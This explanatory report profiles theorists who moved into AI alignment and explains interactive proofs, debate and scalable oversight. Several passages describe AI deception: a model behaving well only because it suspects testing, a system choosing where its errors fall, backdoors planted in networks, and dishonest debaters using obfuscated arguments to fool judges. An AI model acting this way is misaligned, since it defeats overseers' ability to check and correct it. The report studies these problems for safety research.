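# Learning theorists, complexity theorists and statistical physicists who moved into AI alignment

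## What do theorists study, and what does alignment ask of them?

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check what it does. The field has developed around experiments in which researchers train a model, try something on it and measure what happens. Since the mid-2010s, a small number of people from more mathematical fields have joined, including learning theory, complexity theory, cryptography and the statistical physics of learning. Some went to AI companies, others to nonprofits, government institutes or university groups. Nobody has systematically counted these moves, so any claim about the group has to rest on named cases.

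The usual reason for wanting theorists is a worry that testing is not enough. Scott Aaronson is a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who spent two years on leave at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, he described progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. He said the fear is that empirical ideas will stop working "when it counts", against a system far more capable than its testers. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, advises the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set up. On UK AISI's list of advisers, she argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". Training is a search through an enormous space of possible behaviours. A strong enough search tends to find any gap a safeguard leaves, and a proof rules out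 such gaps if its assumptions hold.

The systems in question are neural networks, which are functions made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve or threshold. To train the network, a program starts the weights at random values, runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes training a modern model as millions of simple updates to billions of weights, over trillions of tokens (short fragments of text). Developers choose a few settings, such as the size of each step and the order of the data, but nobody programs the resulting behaviour directly.

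### Four kinds of theory

Learning theory is the mathematics of when and how fast a learner's performance on examples carries over to new cases. In its best-known framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner succeeds if it has a high probability of picking a rule with a low error rate. A typical result relates the number of examples a learner needs to the richness of the set of rules it can choose from. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the set can label in every possible way. The required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, whatever the source of the examples, as long as the new cases come from the same source.

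Complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or interaction a computational problem requires. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Theorists roughly equate this with efficiency, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such algorithms. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) explains that a timetable or a route can be hard to find but quick to check. Whether every problem that is easy to check is also easy to solve has been an open question since 1971. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, many more problems, such as determining who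 wins certain board games under perfect play.

The field's main tool is the reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second also solves the first. The standard target is 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Theorists call any problem with this property NP-hard. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Lance Fortnow, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch finds this a better reason to believe that P and NP differ than the long record of failed attempts to solve 3-SAT quickly.

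Theorists can seldom prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that one problem is hard (a hardness assumption) and use reductions to show that others are hard if it is. Some of these assumptions are safer than others, and events in 2026 have weakened confidence in them. Fortnow's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) named three that he thought strong enough to leave some doubt, though he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. The first was that certain problems need large circuits (networks of logic gates), which would imply that efficient algorithms never need random choices. The second was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate certain problems. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reported that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it in October 2026. The third was the strong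 form of the exponential time hypothesis. The basic hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. Later that month OpenAI refuted both forms with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

That algorithm is still nowhere near polynomial time, and P versus NP remains open. Fortnow adds, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that refuting the hypothesis does not make the many hardness results derived from it false. They have lost their support, though, and any alignment result that rests on a hardness assumption could lose its support in the same way.

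Complexity classes such as P and NP concern the worst case, so an algorithm must succeed on every possible input, and a problem counts as hard even if the difficult inputs are rare. Average-case analysis concerns typical inputs from a stated distribution. Cryptography, the study of systems that an adversary with limited computing power cannot break, needs problems that are hard on average. Users pick their keys at random, so a code is useless if attackers can break it for most keys, even if the few others are very hard to break.

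A typical result in cryptography starts from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. If they exist, so do pseudorandom functions. A short secret key determines each such function's values, which look random to any efficient observer without the key. The proof is a reduction, showing that an observer who could tell the difference could also reverse the one-way function. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, write that bank transactions and nuclear secrets would be at risk if AI solved P versus NP. That follows only if P equals NP and the proof provides a practical algorithm. A proof that they differ would break no codes, and by itself would not show that any code is safe. Particular systems may be broken even without an answer to P versus NP, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT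 HOLY SHIT*, expects some of the new AI-discovered algorithms to break cryptography now in use.

Statistical physics began with gases and magnets, where nobody can follow each particle but a few bulk quantities such as temperature obey simple laws. The statistical physics of learning applies the same methods to neural networks, treating the weights like particles, to predict how a typical large network behaves. Its classic example is the perceptron, a single unit with N weights, which has to reproduce random yes-or-no labels. When N is large, the perceptron can almost always fit a set of fewer than 2N examples and almost never a larger one. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition. Thomas Cover proved this result by a counting argument in 1965. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner derived it again with techniques from the physics of disordered magnets, and her method also covered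 cases that Cover's did not. The 2N threshold is an average-case result, meaning that it describes what is likely for random labels but guarantees nothing about any particular data set.

### Three problems in search of a theory

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the Alignment Project two aims: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both aims raise technical problems that look, at least superficially, like problems theorists already know.

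One problem is supervision. People already struggle to judge some of what AI systems produce, and scalable oversight is the study of methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Complexity theory models this situation as an interactive proof. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* likewise describes a trusted verifier with limited computing power facing a stronger prover that it cannot trust. In an interactive proof, the verifier runs in polynomial time, tosses coins and questions the prover over several rounds. An honest prover must be able to convince it of any true claim, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with tiny probability. The theorem IP = PSPACE states that this works for exactly the problems in PSPACE, so a verifier can check answers to problems it could never solve alone. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker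 judge, grew out of this idea.

Aaronson pointed out a weakness in the analogy in *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 post that announced his leave. For NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP), theorists conjecture an exponential gap between the difficulty of finding a solution and that of recognising one. Machine learning also shows a gap, for instance between generating a picture of a cat and telling it from other pictures, but it is much smaller. How much a weak judge gains from checking instead of solving is therefore partly an empirical question about real tasks.

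The second problem is interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network does by examining its weights and internal activity. Complexity theory and cryptography both bear on it, at first discouragingly. Aaronson cites as NP-hard the question of whether any input makes a given network output 1, where 1 might stand for some forbidden action. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one unit for each clause. For the clause "x or not-y or z", the inputs x, y and z get the weights +1, −1 and +1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the unit fires when the sum is at least 0. The sum falls to −1 only when x and z are false and y is true, the one assignment that violates the clause. An output unit then fires if and only if every clause unit does. The network therefore outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for answering this question about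 any network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Cryptographers can deliberately plant a backdoor in a network, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on particular trigger inputs. These are worst-case results about networks that somebody built to be unreadable. They don't show whether ordinary training produces similar networks, so a more modest goal may still be achievable, which is to estimate how a network behaves on average from its weights.

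The third problem is behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or out-of-distribution generalisation. Aaronson argues that alignment as a whole can be seen as a problem of this kind. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, but a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested would give the same answers there as a model with good aims. UK AISI explains that infinitely many functions match the training data but diverge elsewhere, and that which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, which come from its architecture, its training method and the order of its data. Learning theory's classical bounds no longer apply when the new cases come from a different source than the training data. Statistical physics offers another approach, and UK AISI asks whether a few bulk variables could describe a training run well enough to show which "phase"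 it is in and where it is heading.

Even on familiar inputs, a typical guarantee allows a small fraction of failures. An error rate of one in a million means about a thousand errors over a billion uses. Most of these may be harmless if they occur at random, but a capable system with aims of its own might choose where they occur. UK AISI also warns that average-case arguments give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states. The three problems differ in their mathematics, but each tends to involve this choice between guarantees for typical cases and guarantees for all cases.

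### The missing specification

A theorem needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has one for "this system does what we want". Aaronson calls this an obvious difficulty with applying IP = PSPACE to AI. In an interactive proof, the claim might be that a certain formula has no solution. Logic determines whether that is true, and the protocol turns the claim into equations that the verifier can test at random points. No one knows how to write such equations for a system's good intentions, and Aaronson wondered whether doing so would be 90% of the problem. In 2022, when a reader of his blog asked about the computational complexity of alignment, he had similarly replied that most of the difficulty lay in building a framework that defines what it means to align one agent with another, and that any answer would be "a subfield of CS".

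People disagree about the informal target as well. One contributor to *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objects that "AI systems do what humans want" is a definition about domination, and that parents do not raise children to obey them for life. Another of Aaronson's readers doubted that AI could align with human values when humans do not agree on them. Aaronson answered that AI will affect the world either way, and that spelling out what counts as a good effect can be part of the research. That is a fair defence of working on the problem, but it does not give theorists a definition they can use in a theorem.

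Mathematics has a small-scale version of the gap between an AI system's instructions and the wishes behind them. Lean is a program that checks proofs line by line, and AI companies have used it to certify many of their recent results. A person or a model must first translate the theorem into Lean's language, and Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that if the translation contains a mistake, Lean verifies a different theorem from the intended one. Mathematicians can at least compare the translation with the original theorem, but an AI system's instructions can't be checked this way because the wishes behind them aren't written down.

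Theorists get around this by proving theorems about a substitute for the specification. Some use human judgement, counting an answer as right if a careful judge would endorse it. Any faults in the judge then carry over to what the theorem guarantees. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among these faults. UK AISI also notes that such biases are strongly correlated across judges, so adding more judges does not average them out.

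Others look for a narrower property that they can define mathematically. UK AISI would like a formal definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, because the existing theorems about its preferred form of debate guarantee nothing on questions that have no perfect answer. Its first guess is that a system counts as honest if no small circuit (roughly, a simple program) can tell the system's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Presumably, if a simple program can spot the mistakes, the system could have avoided them. This definition is precise enough to prove things about, though no proof can settle whether it captures what people mean by honesty.

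Even with a good specification, a theorem might not apply to the trained system. Many guarantees about oversight describe an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing its strategy, and UK AISI acknowledges that these guarantees apply only if training gets close enough to that state.

### Who counts as having moved

In this report, a theorist has moved into alignment if they trained as a researcher in one of the four fields and then did sustained work on alignment or safety, either in a job or in a continuing line of research. A single paper is not enough. Training in the theory of quantum computing counts as complexity theory, since much of the work in that area concerns what quantum computers can and cannot do efficiently.

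Aaronson had worked on quantum computing for about two decades before he joined OpenAI in 2022, and by his own account he had kept his distance from AI risk. UK AISI has looked for more people like him. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Geoffrey Irving (2025) invited experts in complexity theory and learning dynamics, including some with no previous work on safety.

People who were interested in alignment all along are borderline cases. Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's student at MIT, worked part-time on AI safety throughout his doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley, then left quantum computing entirely for safety. Simon Marshall, now on UK AISI's alignment team, completed a few safety projects while writing his thesis at Leiden on topics that included quantum complexity theory. They brought the same tools as Aaronson, so their results count fully as evidence of whether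 those tools work. Their careers are weaker evidence that alignment drew theorists away from other problems, because some of them may have been heading towards alignment from the start.

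## Who moved, where did they go, and why?

The theorists with the best-documented moves differ in how much they gave up. Some left academic research, or the prospect of it, for a full-time job in alignment. Others took leave from a university and went back, split their time between a university and an outside employer, or stayed in their posts and found funding for alignment research there. The difference matters because someone who abandons another career has risked more on alignment than someone with a professorship to return to.

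### Full departures

Paul Christiano's career connects several of the others. He took a course from Aaronson at MIT, and his course project became their joint paper on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying. He then went to Berkeley to work with Umesh Vazirani, who had been Aaronson's adviser. Accounts of Christiano's doctorate differ, but each puts him in one of the four fields. Aaronson places the doctorate in quantum computing. Filan (2021), introducing Christiano on the AI safety podcast AXRP, calls it a PhD in learning theory, and Christiano's own profile for MATS, a training programme in alignment research, lists "statistical learning theory" (*Paul Christiano*).

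Paul Christiano was advising people on AI risk while still a student. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked for his views in a conversation summarised in *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015). He thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI but might also help against other threats to human survival. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

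Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and joined OpenAI, where he helped to start the safety group and led alignment research until 2021. While there, he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers human raters prefer. He then left to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that spring, he said that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner, but Geoffrey Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he used to talk with were also leaving.

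He stayed at OpenAI as long as he did because he wanted AI companies to have strong teams applying the best available methods to their most advanced models. This was partly because he feared a failure caused by poor work under pressure, and partly because such teams would have to test and adopt any big new idea. He was also more hopeful about theory than the people around him, giving roughly even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that should, on paper, align powerful systems. He thought most of his colleagues considered this unlikely but were glad to see him try.

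Christiano's next two moves took him away from theory. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, where his job was to design and run tests of advanced models for capabilities relevant to national security. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is now a senior adviser there.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He said the committee's work had become more important because AI capabilities had advanced very rapidly in the past year while alignment remained a difficult technical problem. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he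 was joining both boards. In his government role he now recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, which were the main part of that job in 2024.

ARC has since hired other theorists, including Eric Neyman, whom Aaronson introduces in his spring 2025 post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. Neyman had been a doctoral student of Tim Roughgarden at Columbia. Roughgarden works on algorithmic game theory, the study of computation among participants who each pursue their own interests. The field borders on complexity theory and shares many of its methods, so Neyman fits the definition of a theorist, though a little loosely.

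Neyman and Christiano both went into alignment at the end of a doctorate, when most researchers change jobs anyway, whereas Daniel Murfet gave up an established position. In MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he describes himself as until recently a professional mathematician at the University of Melbourne, working on algebraic geometry, logic, some mathematical physics and, most recently, statistical learning theory. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that works on singular learning theory. *Announcing Timaeus* had listed him as research director in late 2023, while he was still at Melbourne. He is also a borderline case by training, because he came to learning theory in mid-career from pure mathematics.

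### Leaves, joint posts and grants

Aaronson planned to spend one year at OpenAI, working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety mostly from home in Texas, and then return to full-time teaching and quantum computing, which he called his "main intellectual love in life". He kept 30% of his time for his students and for running the university's Quantum Information Center. He stayed a second year, and his home page lists him as on leave for the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24.

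Shortly before Aaronson's leave ended, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, resigned from OpenAI, and the company divided their Superalignment team among other groups. That month, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he expected his main identity would always be as an academic. He had been a temporary contractor with no equity in the company. He was open to similar arrangements in future, but never wanted a job that required him to speak for an organisation or censor himself about the main problems he worked on.

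After returning to Austin, Aaronson set up an alignment group with outside money. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists the amount as $1,650,000 over three years, for research on several topics that involve both AI safety and computational complexity. In spring 2025 he had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on such problems and was advertising for postdocs. He planned to continue work he had begun at OpenAI, on topics including interpretability and backdoors, and to run the group partly as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science. Some of his students were working closely with ARC.

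The grant added a subject to Aaronson's research, but he also kept his earlier one. His home page still describes his research interests as quantum computers and complexity theory, and all the courses it lists since his return are on quantum computing.

Boaz Barak works on OpenAI's alignment team while holding a post at Harvard. He received his doctorate in 2004 from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, with a thesis on cryptography supervised by Oded Goldreich, and later wrote a standard textbook on complexity theory with Sanjeev Arora. He joined OpenAI's technical staff in January 2024, a job that Barak (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists under "extended visits". In autumn 2025 he began dividing his time more evenly, and his home page describes him as part time at both Harvard and OpenAI.

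Barak's interests had been shifting for some years. In 2019 he published a paper with Sutskever on why neural networks sometimes perform worse and then better as they get larger. In 2023 he spoke at an OpenAI workshop on alignment and, with Sitan Chen and Sham Kakade, won a National Science Foundation grant for theoretical work on the safety of generative AI. The joint post has also brought the subject into his teaching. He taught a Harvard course on AI safety in autumn 2025, and Barak (2026) has been posting students' notes from the next year's version, whose lecturers included the machine learning researcher John Schulman and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. Harvard may also be losing some of his time as an adviser. He says on his home page that he is not looking for students or postdocs to advise on his own, but does not give the reason.

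People earlier in their careers can have a looser arrangement. Mike Winer is a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and has an official affiliation with ARC. He invited a researcher with a background in statistical physics to visit ARC for two weeks, and the visitor described the experience in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. ARC gave the visitor small projects suited to that background, and much of the daily work was arguing at a whiteboard about hard combinatorics problems. The visit was too short to count as a move, but ARC usually hires researchers through a similar visit of about ten weeks, after which they stay on full time if both sides are happy.

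| Person | Training | Where they went | When | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Quantum computing and learning theory | OpenAI, then ARC, the US government and the OpenAI Foundation board | 2017, 2021, 2024 and 2026 | Full departure after a doctorate |
| Eric Neyman | Theoretical computer science, near algorithmic game theory | ARC | By spring 2025 | Full departure after a doctorate |
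| Daniel Murfet | Pure mathematics, later learning theory | Timaeus | 2023, full time from 2025 | Joint post, then full departure |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum computing and complexity theory | OpenAI, then an alignment group at UT Austin | 2022–2024, then from 2025 | Leave, then a grant at his own university |
| Boaz Barak | Cryptography and complexity theory | OpenAI, while at Harvard | January 2024 onwards | Extended visit, then joint post |
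| Mike Winer | Physics | ARC, while at the Institute for Advanced Study | By 2026 | Affiliation during a postdoc |

Irving is not in the table, although he has worked for years on using ideas from complexity theory to supervise AI. His account of his recent career, *Reflections on AISI*, covers DeepMind, UK AISI and a new alignment nonprofit he is starting in California, but it does not show that he trained as a theorist. He is relevant here because he has worked with theorists and recruited them.

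### The reasons they gave

Aaronson has explained his move in the most detail. It began when several readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment. He replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that someone might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle, because he had a terrible record with topics he worked on only out of duty. Leike saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

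Aaronson took the job before settling on a research question. In the week before he started, he was still weighing three: how much data a learner needs when one wrong query could be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a network's output and how hard such explanations are to find, and how a weak agent could check a stronger one. The discussion below the forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* raises the question of whether turning alignment into neat mathematical puzzles has ever won over anyone whom the general arguments would not have persuaded. Aaronson comes close to being an example, though he was persuaded by the promise of a puzzle before he had one.

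Experimental progress seems to have mattered more to him than any theorem. In an interview with Filan, he recalled that he was very sceptical at first and wondered why OpenAI wanted a quantum computing theorist when other people knew far more about AI. He said he had stayed away for so long because a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, so that researchers have an outside check on their mistakes. Quantum computing had a precise theory decades before it had interesting machines, while deep learning had enormous amounts of data and almost no theory. Alignment had neither, and much of it resembled theology to him, though he said he did not mean this as an insult.

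The language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2 changed his mind, because researchers could now test ideas about safety on real systems. Christiano's attempts at a mathematical theory also encouraged him, though he compared them to quantum computing theory in 1992. He joined OpenAI largely because the field had become more empirical, although OpenAI wanted him for his theoretical work.

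Some critics complained that he had waited until alignment was respectable. In 2022 he admitted this, but said he thought the best time to join a fringe subject was when it had a visible path into the mainstream, because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. He allowed that this reasoning might be self-serving. Two years later, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that avoiding the subject for 15 years now looked like "a huge mistake".

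Murfet's reasons were more personal. He has traced his change of direction to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He had found mathematics worth the effort because it gave him the chance to make new ideas arrive meaningfully sooner, and he began to think that machines would eventually do the same work for a few cents. He became less interested in his old topics and more interested in how learning machines work. He became concerned about safety later, partly through one of his students. The idea of AI doing mathematics was still speculative when he changed direction, but it now worries many more mathematicians.

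Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist from outside the four fields, gave urgency as his reason for moving. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that within days of winning a Fields Medal, he announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He told the *Toronto Star*, whose headline described the move as a leave, that AI safety was the most important question of our time. The year before, he had co-written a paper about futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared the appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Brilliance in one subject may be of little use in another, a concern that also applies to theorists from the four fields.

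People who have moved into alignment disagree about the best place to do the work. Tsimerman believes the best place for him is inside an AI company. Christiano left one to do theory. When Irving moved from DeepMind to UK AISI, he thought that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged at a company, where researchers have better access to the most advanced models. He has since called this "a bad take". He argues that some experiments do need that access, but that shared culture and groupthink confine company safety teams to a fairly narrow range of strategies, and outside groups may find the ones that work. His argument has some force for theorists, since much of their work depends little on access to frontier models.

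Aaronson's case also suggests that researchers often become interested in AI safety before they get funding for it. Before he had the grant, he said he would turn some of his academic work towards AI safety, recruit students for it and apply for funding. But the timing of the grant may have mattered to the people around him. When he announced it, he was also applying for money to continue his quantum research and was not sure of getting it, because the National Science Foundation had just halved the number of its graduate fellowships. Students who need a paid position are less free than a tenured professor to ignore which subject has funding.

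Outsiders find it harder to judge employers' reasons for hiring these researchers. Aaronson raised the possibility that OpenAI had hired him only to be able to point to a well-known scientist working on AI safety. He couldn't rule this out, but the company's safety researchers had impressed him with how seriously they discussed the technical questions. Some of them were more eager than he was to apply theorems about interactive proofs to AI. Sutskever also argued to him that proof matters more than usual in safety.

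### Who is missing

These six careers are a small, non-random sample, and they are not independent of each other. Christiano studied with Aaronson, then helped to build the safety group at the company that later hired Aaronson. Christiano also founded the organisation that Neyman and Winer joined, which now works with Aaronson's students. Barak had published with one of the two people who recruited Aaronson. Personal contact clearly matters in a community this small, but theorists who moved into alignment without it would be harder to notice, so these cases probably exaggerate how often a friend or former student prompts the move.

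A list of well-known names also overrepresents reversible moves and successful ones. Professors such as Aaronson and Barak can take a leave or a joint post because they have a secure job to return to, whereas a new PhD usually has to choose one career or the other. A theorist who spends ten weeks at ARC, finds that the work doesn't suit them and goes back to their old subject will seldom write about it, and someone who turns down an offer may leave no record. Both cases would be useful evidence about how well theorists' training fits the work.

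Most theorists and mathematicians who join AI companies may not be going there for alignment. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post by an academic mathematician, describes senior researchers leaving for AI companies because they fear AI has made their life's work pointless. According to the post, some people as able as Christiano are going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of catastrophe "for five minutes". The author gives no figures and has an interest in warning readers against such jobs. Still, counting only the people who went to work on safety would miss these moves and overstate how much concern about safety draws theorists and mathematicians into AI.

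## Can a weak judge check a stronger machine?

When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team was most excited by the prospect of using theorems about interactive proofs to make a powerful system tell the truth. Those theorems work very well for computations. Debate is the best-known attempt to extend them to questions that need human judgement, and researchers have studied it mathematically and in experiments with language models.

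### How an interactive proof catches a lie

Suppose a prover claims that no assignment satisfies a logical formula with 30 variables and 100 clauses. Checking this directly could mean trying about a billion assignments. The verifier can avoid that by rewriting the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other. The claim is then that the polynomial's values over all assignments add up to 0.

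In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable free, sums over all settings of the other 29 and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The verifier then picks a random number from about a trillion possibilities, substitutes it for the first variable and asks the prover to justify the value there. They do the same for the second variable in the next round, and so on. After 30 rounds every variable has a number, and the verifier can evaluate the original polynomial at that point without help.

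A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points. At a random point they almost certainly differ, so the prover has another false claim to defend in the next round. Over 30 rounds, the chance that the false total goes undetected is at most 30 × 100 in a trillion, or three in a billion.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered this method, and Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. The verifier still runs in polynomial time, although the prover may need exponential time. Shamir's result, IP = PSPACE, also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof.

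The random numbers are not truth values, so the verifier needs the formula to evaluate the polynomial at them, but human judgement doesn't come with a formula. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds in general once a computation may consult a "black box", which gives answers without revealing how it reached them. A verifier can still check such computations efficiently if two provers compete.

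### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed such a competition in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers treat as something to test.

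In the paper's example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, cost and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If both sides choose their best points, the outcome of that one line is evidence about all the lines they could have followed.

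The paper draws an analogy with complexity theory, in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. If one system gives an answer and the judge checks it, the method covers the problems in NP. If a second system can then reply, the first wins only when it has a statement that no reply can defeat, and the method covers a class that is probably larger. Each further turn adds another condition of the form "there is a statement" or "for every reply", and with a polynomial number of turns, debate covers all of PSPACE. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error.

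Debate can reduce a large question to one small enough for a weak judge to check. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, agree on a program's starting state but disagree about its state after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps. Alice states the program's state at the halfway point, step 524,288. If Bob disagrees, the dispute is now about the first half. If Bob accepts Alice's midpoint, the dispute is about the second half, because they agree on the state at its start but not at its end. Either way, the disputed stretch is now half as long. Ten rounds reduce it to 1,024 steps, and 20 rounds leave a single step. The judge then applies the program's rule once, to a state that both debaters accept, and sees who is right.

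This procedure needs no algebra, so its last step can be a question that a person answers. But Bob has to know the true state at every midpoint, which generally means being able to run the whole program. The program must also be deterministic. If its steps are partly random, a dishonest Alice can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result.

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues study how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's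 length. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that real systems could play their parts.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise a digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when both players had to name a digit first, but only to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested what good play achieves but not whether training would produce it. A larger question was whether people could judge real arguments, and Irving and colleagues warned that people tend to accept arguments for what they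 already believe.

### Obfuscated arguments

Irving hired Beth Barnes to test debate with human debaters and judges, and Filan interviewed her in 2021 about what she had learned. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how the team repeatedly found tricks and changed the rules to stop them. When dishonest debaters dodged questions, the team made both sides state separate claims and select one to examine. Some used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team let opponents cross-examine a copy of the debater that did not know which point the debate had moved on to. Others exaggerated their confidence. A debater who claims a 99.99% chance when the real chance is 98% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time, so the team began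 to score the accuracy of the probabilities.

The team found no way to counter a debater who builds a long, false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this obfuscated argument with a number that is the product of two huge secret primes. A fast test proves that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater says it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if such factoring is infeasible.

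They thought a judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, but were more worried by the physics questions, for which they described a general method a dishonest debater could use. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for that claim, then repeat the process on it. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost any answer.

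Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, so in training the dishonest debater would be rewarded in about 999 of every 1,000 debates. To have a 95% chance, the judge must check 950 steps, which is nearly the whole argument. The honest debater can insist that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument, and in both cases any step the judge examines will almost certainly be correct.

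The difficulty depends on how much one error matters. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false, then checking 30 random steps will expose a false conclusion about 96% of the time.

Obfuscated arguments also undermine the analogy with PSPACE, which assumed that an honest debater can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are restricted to polynomial time, people can trust debate only for problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can toss coins. MA covers arguments that a debater could write out in full, so most of debate's theoretical gain disappears.

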